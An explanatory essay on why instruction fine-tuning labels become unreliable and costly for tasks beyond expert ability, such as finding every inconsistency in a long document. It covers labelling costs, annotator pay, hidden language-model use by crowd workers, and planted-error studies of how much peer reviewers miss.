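# Limits of Human and Model-Written Labels for Instruction Fine-Tuning on Tasks Beyond Expert Ability

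## What does instruction fine-tuning need from its labels, and when is a task beyond experts?

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model to carry out requests rather than merely continue text. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. If a model fresh from pretraining were given an article and a request to summarise it, it would probably just write more of the article, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good responses.

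The responses used in instruction fine-tuning come from an annotator, which may be a person or another model. Anything the annotator supplies for training is called a label. On some tasks, neither the best-qualified people nor the best existing models can produce reliably correct labels. The usual example is reading a very long document to find every inconsistency, subtle bias and missing point.

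### The training objective

One of Xiao and Zhu's example pairs asks the model to extract the main financial figures from an earnings report. The report mentions first-quarter revenue of 10 million dollars and a profit margin of 15%, and the response lists those two figures. Call the request together with the report x, and the response y. Let D be the whole collection of such pairs, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model, with those parameters, gives to the response y after the input x. Fine-tuning searches for the θ that maximises

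Σ log p(y | x; θ), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

The search starts from the pretrained values of θ, so it adjusts an existing model. Because the model writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02. Training raises this log-probability towards 0, the logarithm of 1. The sum usually leaves out the tokens of the request. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, "The completions are what the model actually learns from".

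The sum does not measure whether the label is true. If the annotator had overlooked the profit margin, the same procedure would have raised the probability of giving the revenue and stopping. A label that lists three of a document's five inconsistencies makes the model more likely to list three and stop. So a label needs to be correct and, when the request asks for everything, complete.

The number of examples matters less than one might expect. Xiao and Zhu describe a 65-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and became competitive with models fine-tuned much more heavily. One explanation is that the model already learned the relevant abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only makes it more likely to use them. Lambert adds that later training stages can repair some noise in the fine-tuning data. Both points are more reassuring for summaries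 and translations, which are plentiful on the internet, than for complete lists of the faults in a thousand-page document, which hardly anyone has ever written.

### Three kinds of label and two kinds of annotator

A demonstration is a complete answer for the model to imitate, and the only kind of label that directly fits the objective above. In a comparison, the annotator says which of two or more answers is better. A grade is a score or mark on a single answer. Developers can use comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Grades can also be used to train a reward model, or to help select answers good enough to use as demonstrations.

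OpenAI collected demonstrations, rankings and ratings for InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Its demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. They also rated outputs from 1 to 7 for overall quality, mainly to evaluate the models, and flagged faults such as invented facts. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which a careful contractor can do decently.

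People no longer write most demonstrations. According to Lambert, stronger models now produce better responses than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People are still essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing which answers are true.

This arrangement works as long as some annotator is better at the task than the model being trained. Xiao and Zhu (2025) discuss the case where no such annotator is available in a section of *Natural Language Processing* called "Using Weak Models to Improve Strong Models". The model may already be so strong that developers cannot easily find a better one to label its training data. Human experts may also find it difficult or even infeasible to give a correct and detailed answer to a complex problem. For example, they would struggle to identify inconsistencies, subtle biases or missing key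 points in a very long document without an exhaustive and time-consuming review. Xiao and Zhu's 2026 textbook calls the same section "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", after one proposed remedy, training the strong model on a weaker model's labels.

The wording of the example leaves open the possibility that experts could do the job if they had enough time. That may be true for plain contradictions, but it is much less clear for subtle bias, because two experts with unlimited time may still disagree about what counts as bias. The example combines several difficulties, and telling them apart requires a way to measure how good a label is.

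### Recall, precision and agreement

Suppose a document contains ten problems, and a reader reports eight, of which six are real. The reader's recall is the share of the real problems found, 6 out of 10, or 60%. The reader's precision is the share of the reported problems that are real, 6 out of 8, or 75%.

Precision and recall can differ widely. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), 214 lay readers marked the biased words in short news statements, and their marks were compared with a list made by experienced annotators. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.32, so most of what the readers marked was on the list, but they missed about two-thirds of it. These figures don't measure how much expert readers miss in long documents. Precision is also easier to measure, because it only requires checking what the reader reported. Measuring recall requires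 a full list of the real problems, which is not available when the task is beyond experts.

Where no such list exists, researchers often use agreement between annotators instead. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as biased, and only 4 of their choices overlap. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, for a total of 88%. But two people each marking 10 sentences at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the annotators' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, uses the same principle and can handle more than two annotators. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

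Even a high kappa can hide frequent disagreement on the rare items that matter most. *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a linguist specialising in media bias and a computer scientist, who both labelled 6,191 sentences as factual, biased or quotation. Of the 546 sentences that the specialist called biased, the computer scientist called 284 factual. Judges who reviewed those cases mostly sided with the specialist.

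Nor does agreement establish that anyone is right. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error:

observed label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, β the error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ the annotator's lasting tendencies (including a lack of expertise), and σ passing disturbances such as fatigue. Averaging over many annotators reduces ρ and σ if these errors point in different directions. It does not reduce β, because every annotator faces the same item. If two contradictory passages are 400 pages apart and every annotator misses the contradiction, they all agree on the wrong label. Such a shared mistake is a systematic error, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not average it out.

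### Four ways a task can exceed experts

Sometimes a task is beyond experts because it takes too much reading or attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a 5,000-word story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At that pace, reading a 300,000-word set of contracts once takes 15 to 30 hours. One reading is not enough to find every contradiction, because passages have to be compared with each other. If the contracts make 2,000 separate statements, there are 1,999,000 pairs that might conflict. No lawyer will judge all of them, even though judging any one pair would take only a moment. Chew and colleagues also note that long or technically dense texts tend to produce more labelling errors.

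Other tasks need knowledge that no single annotator has. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A large language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or debunked. An answer might cover how to treat a patient with a heart condition, a kidney condition and a rare metabolic disorder. A cardiologist can judge part of it and a nephrologist another part. A panel of specialists might be able to judge all of it, but somebody would still have to combine their judgments, and the dangerous mistake may lie in how the treatments interact.

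Another obstacle is that experts disagree about what is right, as they do when marking biased wording in news reports. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) reports an alpha of about 0.4 for trained experts who labelled sentences as biased or not. That was well above the 0.21 of an earlier crowdsourced dataset, but far below 1, which would mean perfect agreement. The expert list in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* came from three researchers experienced in such annotation, and their alpha was 0.47. All three marked 119 words as biased. Only two marked another 97 words at first, and the three settled those cases by discussion. For example, two annotators marked "curdling" in the phrase "curdling economy", and all three agreed that it was biased after discussing it.

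That example could be a difference of judgement, or the third annotator may just have missed the word, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Some of the disagreement does seem avoidable, since the two most experienced annotators reached an alpha of 0.61. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, likewise attributes part of its low agreement to guidelines that did not tell annotators whether to label implied attitudes or only explicit ones. It concludes that agreement was too low to rely on either human or model annotations as training data. Chew and colleagues allow that some tasks may have no single μ, because different annotators can each be right by their own standards. If so, better guidelines would make the labels uniform without making them more accurate.

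Finally, a task may be beyond experts because nobody knows the answer yet. The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, that the two-dimensional case was still open in July 2026. An annotator asked at that time to demonstrate a correct solution to this case would have had no known solution to use.

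Real tasks mix these difficulties, and it helps to know which one is at work because money helps with each in a different way. A developer can pay for more hours when a task is very long, or for a larger panel when the knowledge it requires is scattered. When experts disagree, spending more can clarify the disagreement, but the developer then has to decide whose judgement the model should learn. For an open problem, the money funds research, which may fail.

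### Producing an answer and checking one

Annotators can sometimes recognise a correct answer that they could not have produced. This is the main reason to hope that supervision can work on tasks they could not do themselves, because comparing or grading answers only requires them to judge.

Mathematics has the clearest cases of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Work with the AI model Claude Fable led to an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Tao points out that such a map must satisfy far more equations than it has adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it. To verify the counterexample, one computes a single determinant, which is −2, and confirms that three different points map to the same point, so the map cannot be inverted. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*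 (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated 20 July 2026, the day of the announcement.

Language models acting as annotators show a similar pattern. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted. But when the researchers retrained them on a changed answer, the models stated the new answer while still accepting the old one as well. On hard open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. That comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability to check, since a yes-or-no verdict is right about half the time by chance.

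Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei puts sudoku at one end of the range, because it is slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a formal reason why checking can be harder. When a question has many correct answers, a writer needs to produce only one, while a checker must be able to tell borderline right answers from borderline wrong ones.

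Checking that a document contains no inconsistencies is no easier than honestly producing that label in the first place. If a reader reports that page 12 contradicts page 480, an annotator can open both pages and decide. Writing "no inconsistencies found" takes a few seconds, but it gives the annotator no particular pages to check. Confirming it for the contracts above means going through all 1,999,000 pairs, the same search an honest author of the label would have had to make.

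The same difficulty affects comparisons between longer answers. Suppose one review of the contracts lists six problems and another lists eight. An annotator can look up all fourteen entries, remove the false ones and prefer the review with more remaining. The annotator then knows each review's precision and which found more problems, but not the recall of either, because neither list shows how many problems both reviews missed.

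## What does expert labelling cost, and why does the cost rise so fast?

The obvious way to find problems that one reader missed is to pay more readers, and to pay each of them for longer. A simple formula gives the price:

cost = N × h × r × k + S

Here N is the number of examples, h the hours an annotator spends on one example, r the hourly rate, k the number of annotators per example, and S the cost of settling their disagreements.

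Having three experts read each of 10,000 documents of 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, would cost $20 million at $100 an hour. At 250 words a minute, one reading takes 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours, so three readings take 20 hours and cost $2,000 per document. Settling disagreements would add another $2 million if the readers disagree about 12 passages in each document and a fourth expert, at the same rate, spends ten minutes on each passage.

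Because the formula multiplies its first four terms, moderate increases in each can produce an enormous increase in cost. A ten-minute task for one annotator at $20 an hour costs about $3.30. A four-hour task for three specialists at $150 an hour costs $1,800, roughly 540 times as much. Developers have been moving in this direction. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language news feature, follows a copywriter who joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for grading them. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. (Such lists of criteria, called rubrics, can be a cheaper use of experts, since one list can serve to grade many answers.)

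### Why one reading is not enough

Careful labelling takes much longer than reading. The legal dataset CUAD, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released in 2021, marks 41 kinds of clause in 510 commercial contracts. Its creators valued it at over $2 million, assuming at least four reviews of each of its 9,283 pages, 5 to 10 minutes per page for each review, and $500 an hour. That is between 3,100 and 6,200 hours of work, or 6 to 12 hours for an average contract of 18 pages. The hours are more useful than the dollar figure, because $500 is an assumed rate for a lawyer and law students did the first round of labelling, so the project probably spent much less than $2 million. At 500 words a page, the 100,000-word document has 200 pages, and four reviews at CUAD's pace would take 67 to 133 hours, compared with 20 hours for the three plain readings above. CUAD's reviewers also had the advantage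 of knowing which kinds of clause to look for.

Finding contradictions costs more, because 2,000 claims make nearly two million pairs. If an annotator could judge a pair in ten seconds, judging them all would take about 5,550 hours and cost $555,000 for a single document. Labelling 10,000 such documents, with only one annotator each, would cost about $5.6 billion. Doubling a document's length doubles the reading time but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

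In practice, a sensible annotator would sort the claims by subject and compare only those on the same subject. If the 2,000 claims fell into 100 subjects of 20 claims each, only 19,000 pairs would remain, which would take about 53 hours and cost $5,300. But this shortcut misses any contradiction between claims filed under different subjects, such as a delivery date in one annex and a factory closure in another. Even comparing every pair would miss contradictions that arise only when three or more claims are combined. If three clauses each promise a different partner 40% of the profits, any two of them are compatible, but all three add up to 120%. Finding every contradiction of this kind could mean checking sets of three, and 2,000 claims form 1.3 billion such sets.

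So the right value of h for a complete label is between 6.7 and several thousand hours, depending on how many contradictions the developer is willing to miss. Meta's "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" concludes that having people label long inputs is largely impractical.

### What experts earn

Pay varies widely, even within one field. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on the rates recruiters were advertising in October 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median advertised rate on each platform that hires annotators. It covers advertisements from the four weeks to 4 December 2026, not wages paid. For financial advisers, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a single listing. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making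 better use of expert labels, gives the highest figure, up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

| Field | Hourly medians in AITraining.jobs data | Other hourly figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | $20 to $141, depending on the platform | PYMNTS: up to $400 for civil rights attorneys |
| Medicine | $37 to $180, depending on the platform | Unell and colleagues: up to $500 for oncologists |
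| Finance | $18 to $180, depending on the platform | InvestmentNews: $90 to $150 for financial advisers |
| Software | $30 to $110, depending on the platform | PYMNTS: up to $120 for software engineers |
| Maths and science | $90 across all platforms, for roles open to US residents | PYMNTS: $170 for condensed matter physicists |

Some of the spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but location can't explain all of it. Among roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. The $100 in the worked example is a mid-range rate for a specialist. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, reports that in August 2026 the annotation company Surge AI was advertising $75 to $150 an hour for specialists through a subsidiary, and $25 to $50 for generalists.

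A laboratory also pays more than the annotator receives, since most of this work goes through intermediaries. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That would be about $1.5 billion a year. Contrary Research puts Mercor's annualized revenue in mid-2026 at $2 billion. If both figures are right, around a quarter of what clients pay does not reach the contractors. With that margin, the $20 million for reading the 10,000 documents becomes about $27 million.

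Rates used to be lower. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Scale AI, another large data company, initially hired contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines for pennies per task. By the mid-2020s, the work required more expertise. "You now need a lawyer to label stuff," William Falcon, who runs the AI development platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2024). This is probably because an annotator is only worth paying for labels that the model could not produce itself. As models improve, the cheapest annotators can no longer provide such labels, and those who still can are scarcer and charge more.

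### What laboratories spend

Estimates of total spending are rough and often come from people who sell the data. In June 2025 Perrigo quoted an estimate from Garrett Lord, whose company Handshake supplies expert annotators, that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year. *Feeding the machine*, which The Verge published that December, says there are no good statistics, but investors and industry insiders put the total for 2025 at over $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. Chinese laboratories buy from the same suppliers. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

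A growing part of these totals pays for training environments rather than labels in the strict sense. These environments are simulated workplaces or software systems in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a single year. Experts still help design the tasks and the scoring, but the spending does not pay for individual answers.

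A leading laboratory can afford $20 million for one dataset, but a university group or a small company cannot. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The dataset would cost about 0.2% of that. Comparing every pair would cost $5.6 billion with one annotator per document, which is more than half of the industry's estimated spending on human data in 2025. With three annotators per document, it would cost considerably more than that total.

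### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few expensive labels, many cheap ones, or a mixture. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured which choice gives the most accurate model. Their tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. They set a hypothetical price of $1 for a high-quality label, taken from the dataset's correct answers, and usually $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model that they had trained on the task. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels first and the high-quality ones afterwards, and varied how they divided the budget between the two.

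The best way to divide the budget between weak and good labels depended on its size. At $64 or less, it was best to spend everything on weak labels. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture beat either kind alone. At $1,024 and above, only good labels were worth buying. Mallen and Belrose attribute this pattern to how quickly each kind of label stops helping. The model can learn what the task is even from inaccurate labels, so early on it learns more from ten weak labels than from one good label. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, additional money is better spent on correcting their mistakes. If the budget is large enough to train the model fully on good labels, training on weak labels first is unnecessary.

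Mallen and Belrose also got higher accuracy from the same budget by changing the prompt. They put two worked examples with weak labels before each question, which is called a few-shot prompt, and fine-tuned the model on these longer inputs. With a budget of $65, accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. There was no gain at $257, a gain of two points at $1,025 and a gain of one point at $4,097. Using good labels in the prompt instead of weak ones made little difference, which suggests that the examples mainly elicited knowledge the model already had. Larger models also needed fewer labels. About 1,000 good examples did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge on a broad set of exam questions, but 256 elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version.

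The same thresholds probably wouldn't hold for long documents, because a yes-or-no verdict on a short question is far simpler to learn than a complete list of a document's faults. Correct labels were also available to buy in the experiment, but nobody sells them for a task beyond expert ability. If the thresholds did hold, a developer who paid $2,000 for each good label and $200 for each weak one should buy only good labels with a budget of about $2 million or more.

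Cheap human labels may also contain different kinds of errors from the small model's labels. Contrary Research reports that Surge relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion. Surge's staff judged 30% of the original labels, which came from workers in India, to be severely wrong. One annotator had labelled the sarcastic comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells more expensive labels, so it had an interest in finding mistakes, but the example is convincing. Such errors are systematic because annotators who do not know a culture's jokes will tend to misread the same ones.

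A developer can also save money by choosing which examples the experts label. Mallen and Belrose tried using expert labels for the questions the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257, although the experts had to wait for the first stage of training to finish. Unell and colleagues worked on the related problem of measuring how closely a model that grades texts agrees with human experts. Their method has several other models grade every text, which is cheap. It then draws random subsets of the texts and keeps the one on which the grading model agrees with the other models about as much as it does overall. The experts label only that subset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the number of expert labels needed by 32.5%, and on a set of medical texts it saved up to $1,042. The method reduces the number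 of labels, N, but not the hours that each long document takes.

### Annotators who use language models

A developer who pays for human judgement may receive a model's answer instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, which showed when a worker had pasted in text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

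In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues then tested whether they could stop crowd workers from using language models. About 30% of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The summaries written with models were of high quality but resembled each other. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use models contained fewer of the original text's key terms. A developer who enforces such a ban may therefore get more labels written by people, but of somewhat lower quality.

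Later work found similar levels in surveys. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, reports that 34% of participants on an online research platform admitted using language models to help answer open-ended questions. Detection has also become harder. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless or automated answers.

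All these participants were doing short tasks, mostly for low pay. Specialists earning $150 an hour may cheat less because they have more to lose if caught, but they also have more to gain from a shortcut. A model can read a 100,000-word document in minutes. An annotator who would need a full working day will be tempted to use one, especially if the model's list of problems looks better than anything a tired reader could write. Companies try to prevent this, or at least to watch for poor work. The copywriter in the 凤凰网 feature had to install monitoring software before starting, and Surge gives its annotators hidden quizzes, according to Contrary Research. But a quiz needs questions with known answers, and an annotator who relies on a good model will probably pass.

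Undisclosed model use raises the price of human judgement. If 30% of labels come from models, a developer who pays $100 per hour of supposed human work is paying about $143 per hour of actual human work, without knowing which hours those are. It also weakens the case for having three readers. If two of them consult the same model, the developer has paid three experts for something closer to two independent opinions. Those two readers are likely to overlook the same contradiction, and their agreement will make the incomplete label look more trustworthy.

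### What money cannot buy

Paying more experts can fix a shortage of hours if enough qualified people exist. Three readings of the 10,000 documents take 200,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 100 people. Mercor alone has 30,000 contractors, although they earn an average of only about $133 a day, which is little more than an hour's work at specialist rates. Comparing every pair of claims once would take about 55 million hours, which would occupy all 30,000 full-time for most of a year.

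For the most specialised work, the shortage of qualified people is a tighter limit than money. Mercor's product manager Osvald Nitski told Fast Company Middle East that the company was sometimes looking for named individuals, because so few people in the world could meet the standard. If the 10,000 documents concerned a field with 50 qualified readers, each willing to spend five hours a week on them, three readings of each document would take about 15 years. Higher pay would not add qualified readers within a month, though it might persuade the 50 to work longer hours and might draw more people into the field over a decade.

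The formula cannot be used for an open research problem, because no one knows what h is or whether any number of hours would be enough.

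## How much do expert readers miss in a long document?

Paying three experts to read a document is worthwhile only if they find most of its problems. Medical journals have used planted errors to measure recall without a full list of a document's real problems. Someone adds mistakes to a publishable paper and sends it to the journal's usual reviewers. Each reviewer's recall is the share of the planted mistakes that the review mentions.

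### Planted errors in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, with the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Some reviewers dropped out, leaving between 418 and 522 for each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of them. They did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, or about a fifth, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on scientific publishing.

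All three papers described randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that they kept to topics that matter in every area of health care, such as medical records.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance is supposed to decide who gets which treatment, and the results are unreliable if something else does. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues warn editors particularly about errors concerning a study's context. These may be harder to notice because judging the context may take knowledge from outside the paper, whereas a reader can check the randomisation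 in the methods section.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In the 1990s Godlee and two colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference. Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers with a fictitious manuscript and reported the same difficulty in 1998.

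Some reviewers could have found more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers sent the paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper, but an annotator asked to list every problem has a reason to continue. These experiments therefore probably understate what a motivated reader can find. Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, though, because the BMJ reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no fatal flaw to stop at and still found fewer errors than the others.

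### Contradictions that nobody planted

Noticing errors of method, unlike noticing inconsistencies, can take statistical training. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) describes a test closer to the long-document task. The test used a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 discrepancies, defined as statements or results that cannot all be true. In one table, a measurement falls from 1,546 to 1,539, but the report gives the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Cole and colleagues asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies.

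On average, the readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. 82% missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values.

Half of these readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes, so 95.3% is too pessimistic for experts working carefully. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. Many readers had also drifted from the task. When Cole and colleagues questioned them afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables. Others had been comparing the treatment groups or looking for conclusions, as people normally do when they read a paper. An annotator could easily do the same a hundred pages into a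 contract.

Cole and colleagues had found 37 discrepancies before the experiment through their own prolonged analysis of the report. The readers found two more, so even these specialists' list was incomplete, and there may well be other discrepancies that both groups missed.

### What training adds

The BMJ experiment also tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a control group received neither. The workshop and the package both covered how to appraise a randomised trial, which was the skill the test papers required.

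On the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. Training therefore helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine errors. On the third paper, about six months later, the control group found 2.71, the workshop group 3.18 and the self-taught group 3.37. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. About four-fifths of the participants who gave an opinion on either course had expected it to improve their reviews.

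Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which summarises ten studies, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from a single study of 418 reviewers, which appears to be the BMJ experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results.

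Adding a reader with a different skill may help more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised experiments at medical journals. Training did not improve the reviews, and checklists did not improve the final papers. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations. This result comes from two small experiments at one Spanish journal, which measured the quality of the revised papers rather than the number of errors found. Still, a statistician plausibly notices things that a second clinician would miss, as the first did.

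### From a journal article to a case file

Paid annotators might do better than journal reviewers, who are almost always unpaid and have to fit reviewing around their own research (Drozdz and Ladomery, *The Peer Review Process*, 2024). The BMJ reviewers also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them either more careful or less. A few discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the papers must be sound, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

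Annotators would face much longer documents, however, and length probably makes the task harder as well as slower. Contradictory statements in a trial report are often in the same table, or in the abstract and the results, so a reader can see both within a few minutes. A reader of a case file may reach the second statement days after the first and no longer remember the exact figure. None of these experiments used a book-length document, so they don't show how quickly recall falls with length. I expect it to fall faster for contradictions between distant pages than for errors visible within one paragraph.

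### How many readers it takes

Developers can also combine the lists of several readers. If each reader finds a share r of the errors, and one reader's misses have no bearing on another's, then n readers together find

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.29, a single reader misses 71% of the errors. Five readers all miss a given error with probability 0.71⁵, or about 18%, so together they find about 82%.

Real readers do worse than this because they tend to miss the same hard errors. Suppose a document has nine errors, and two-thirds of readers find each of the three easy ones, but only a tenth find each of the six hard ones. The average reader still finds 29% of the errors, but five readers together now find only about 60%, because they mostly find the same easy ones.

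| Number of readers | Found together if all errors are equally hard | Found together if three are easy and six are hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 82% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |
| 25 | over 99% | 95% |

Finding 95% of the errors takes nine readers if the errors are equally hard to find, and 25 if they are not. At about $667 for each plain reading, checking the 100,000-word document costs about $6,000 in the first case and nearly $17,000 in the second. Adding readers does not help with errors that no reader can see.

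The heart failure report shows that some real errors can be much harder to notice than others. All 260 readers missed the impossible severity score. If each reader had had the same 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about four in a million.

A smaller panel of more practised readers did much better. For Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently read 100 trial reports, half of which journals had retracted. They pooled their lists, and a fourth, senior scientist joined them to check every entry. All four had to accept a discrepancy before it counted. The final list had 479 entries:

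| Who had found the discrepancy | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the three readers | 299 | 62% |
| Two of the three | 78 | 16% |
| All three | 69 | 14% |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 | 7% |

On average, each of the three readers had found 46% of the final list. That overstates their recall, because the list leaves out anything that all four scientists missed. Some discrepancies also seem to have been easy for everyone. All three readers found the same 69, but they would have had only about 47 in common if each reader had a 46% chance of finding any given discrepancy.

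The same figures show that a majority vote is a bad way to combine such lists. Keeping only the discrepancies that at least two of the three readers found would have left 147 and discarded 69% of the real ones, even though the scientists accepted those as soon as a colleague pointed them out. For contradictions, it is better to collect everything that any reader reports and have the others check each entry. This adds little work, since they only need to look at the passages in question.

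### False confidence in a search

People can also be badly wrong about how much they have found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a system that lawyers used to search roughly 350,000 pages of text. It retrieved less than 20% of the documents relevant to a particular search. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the searchers believed they had found over 75%. If they had found 200 relevant documents, they would have thought that at most 67 were missing, when more than 800 were.

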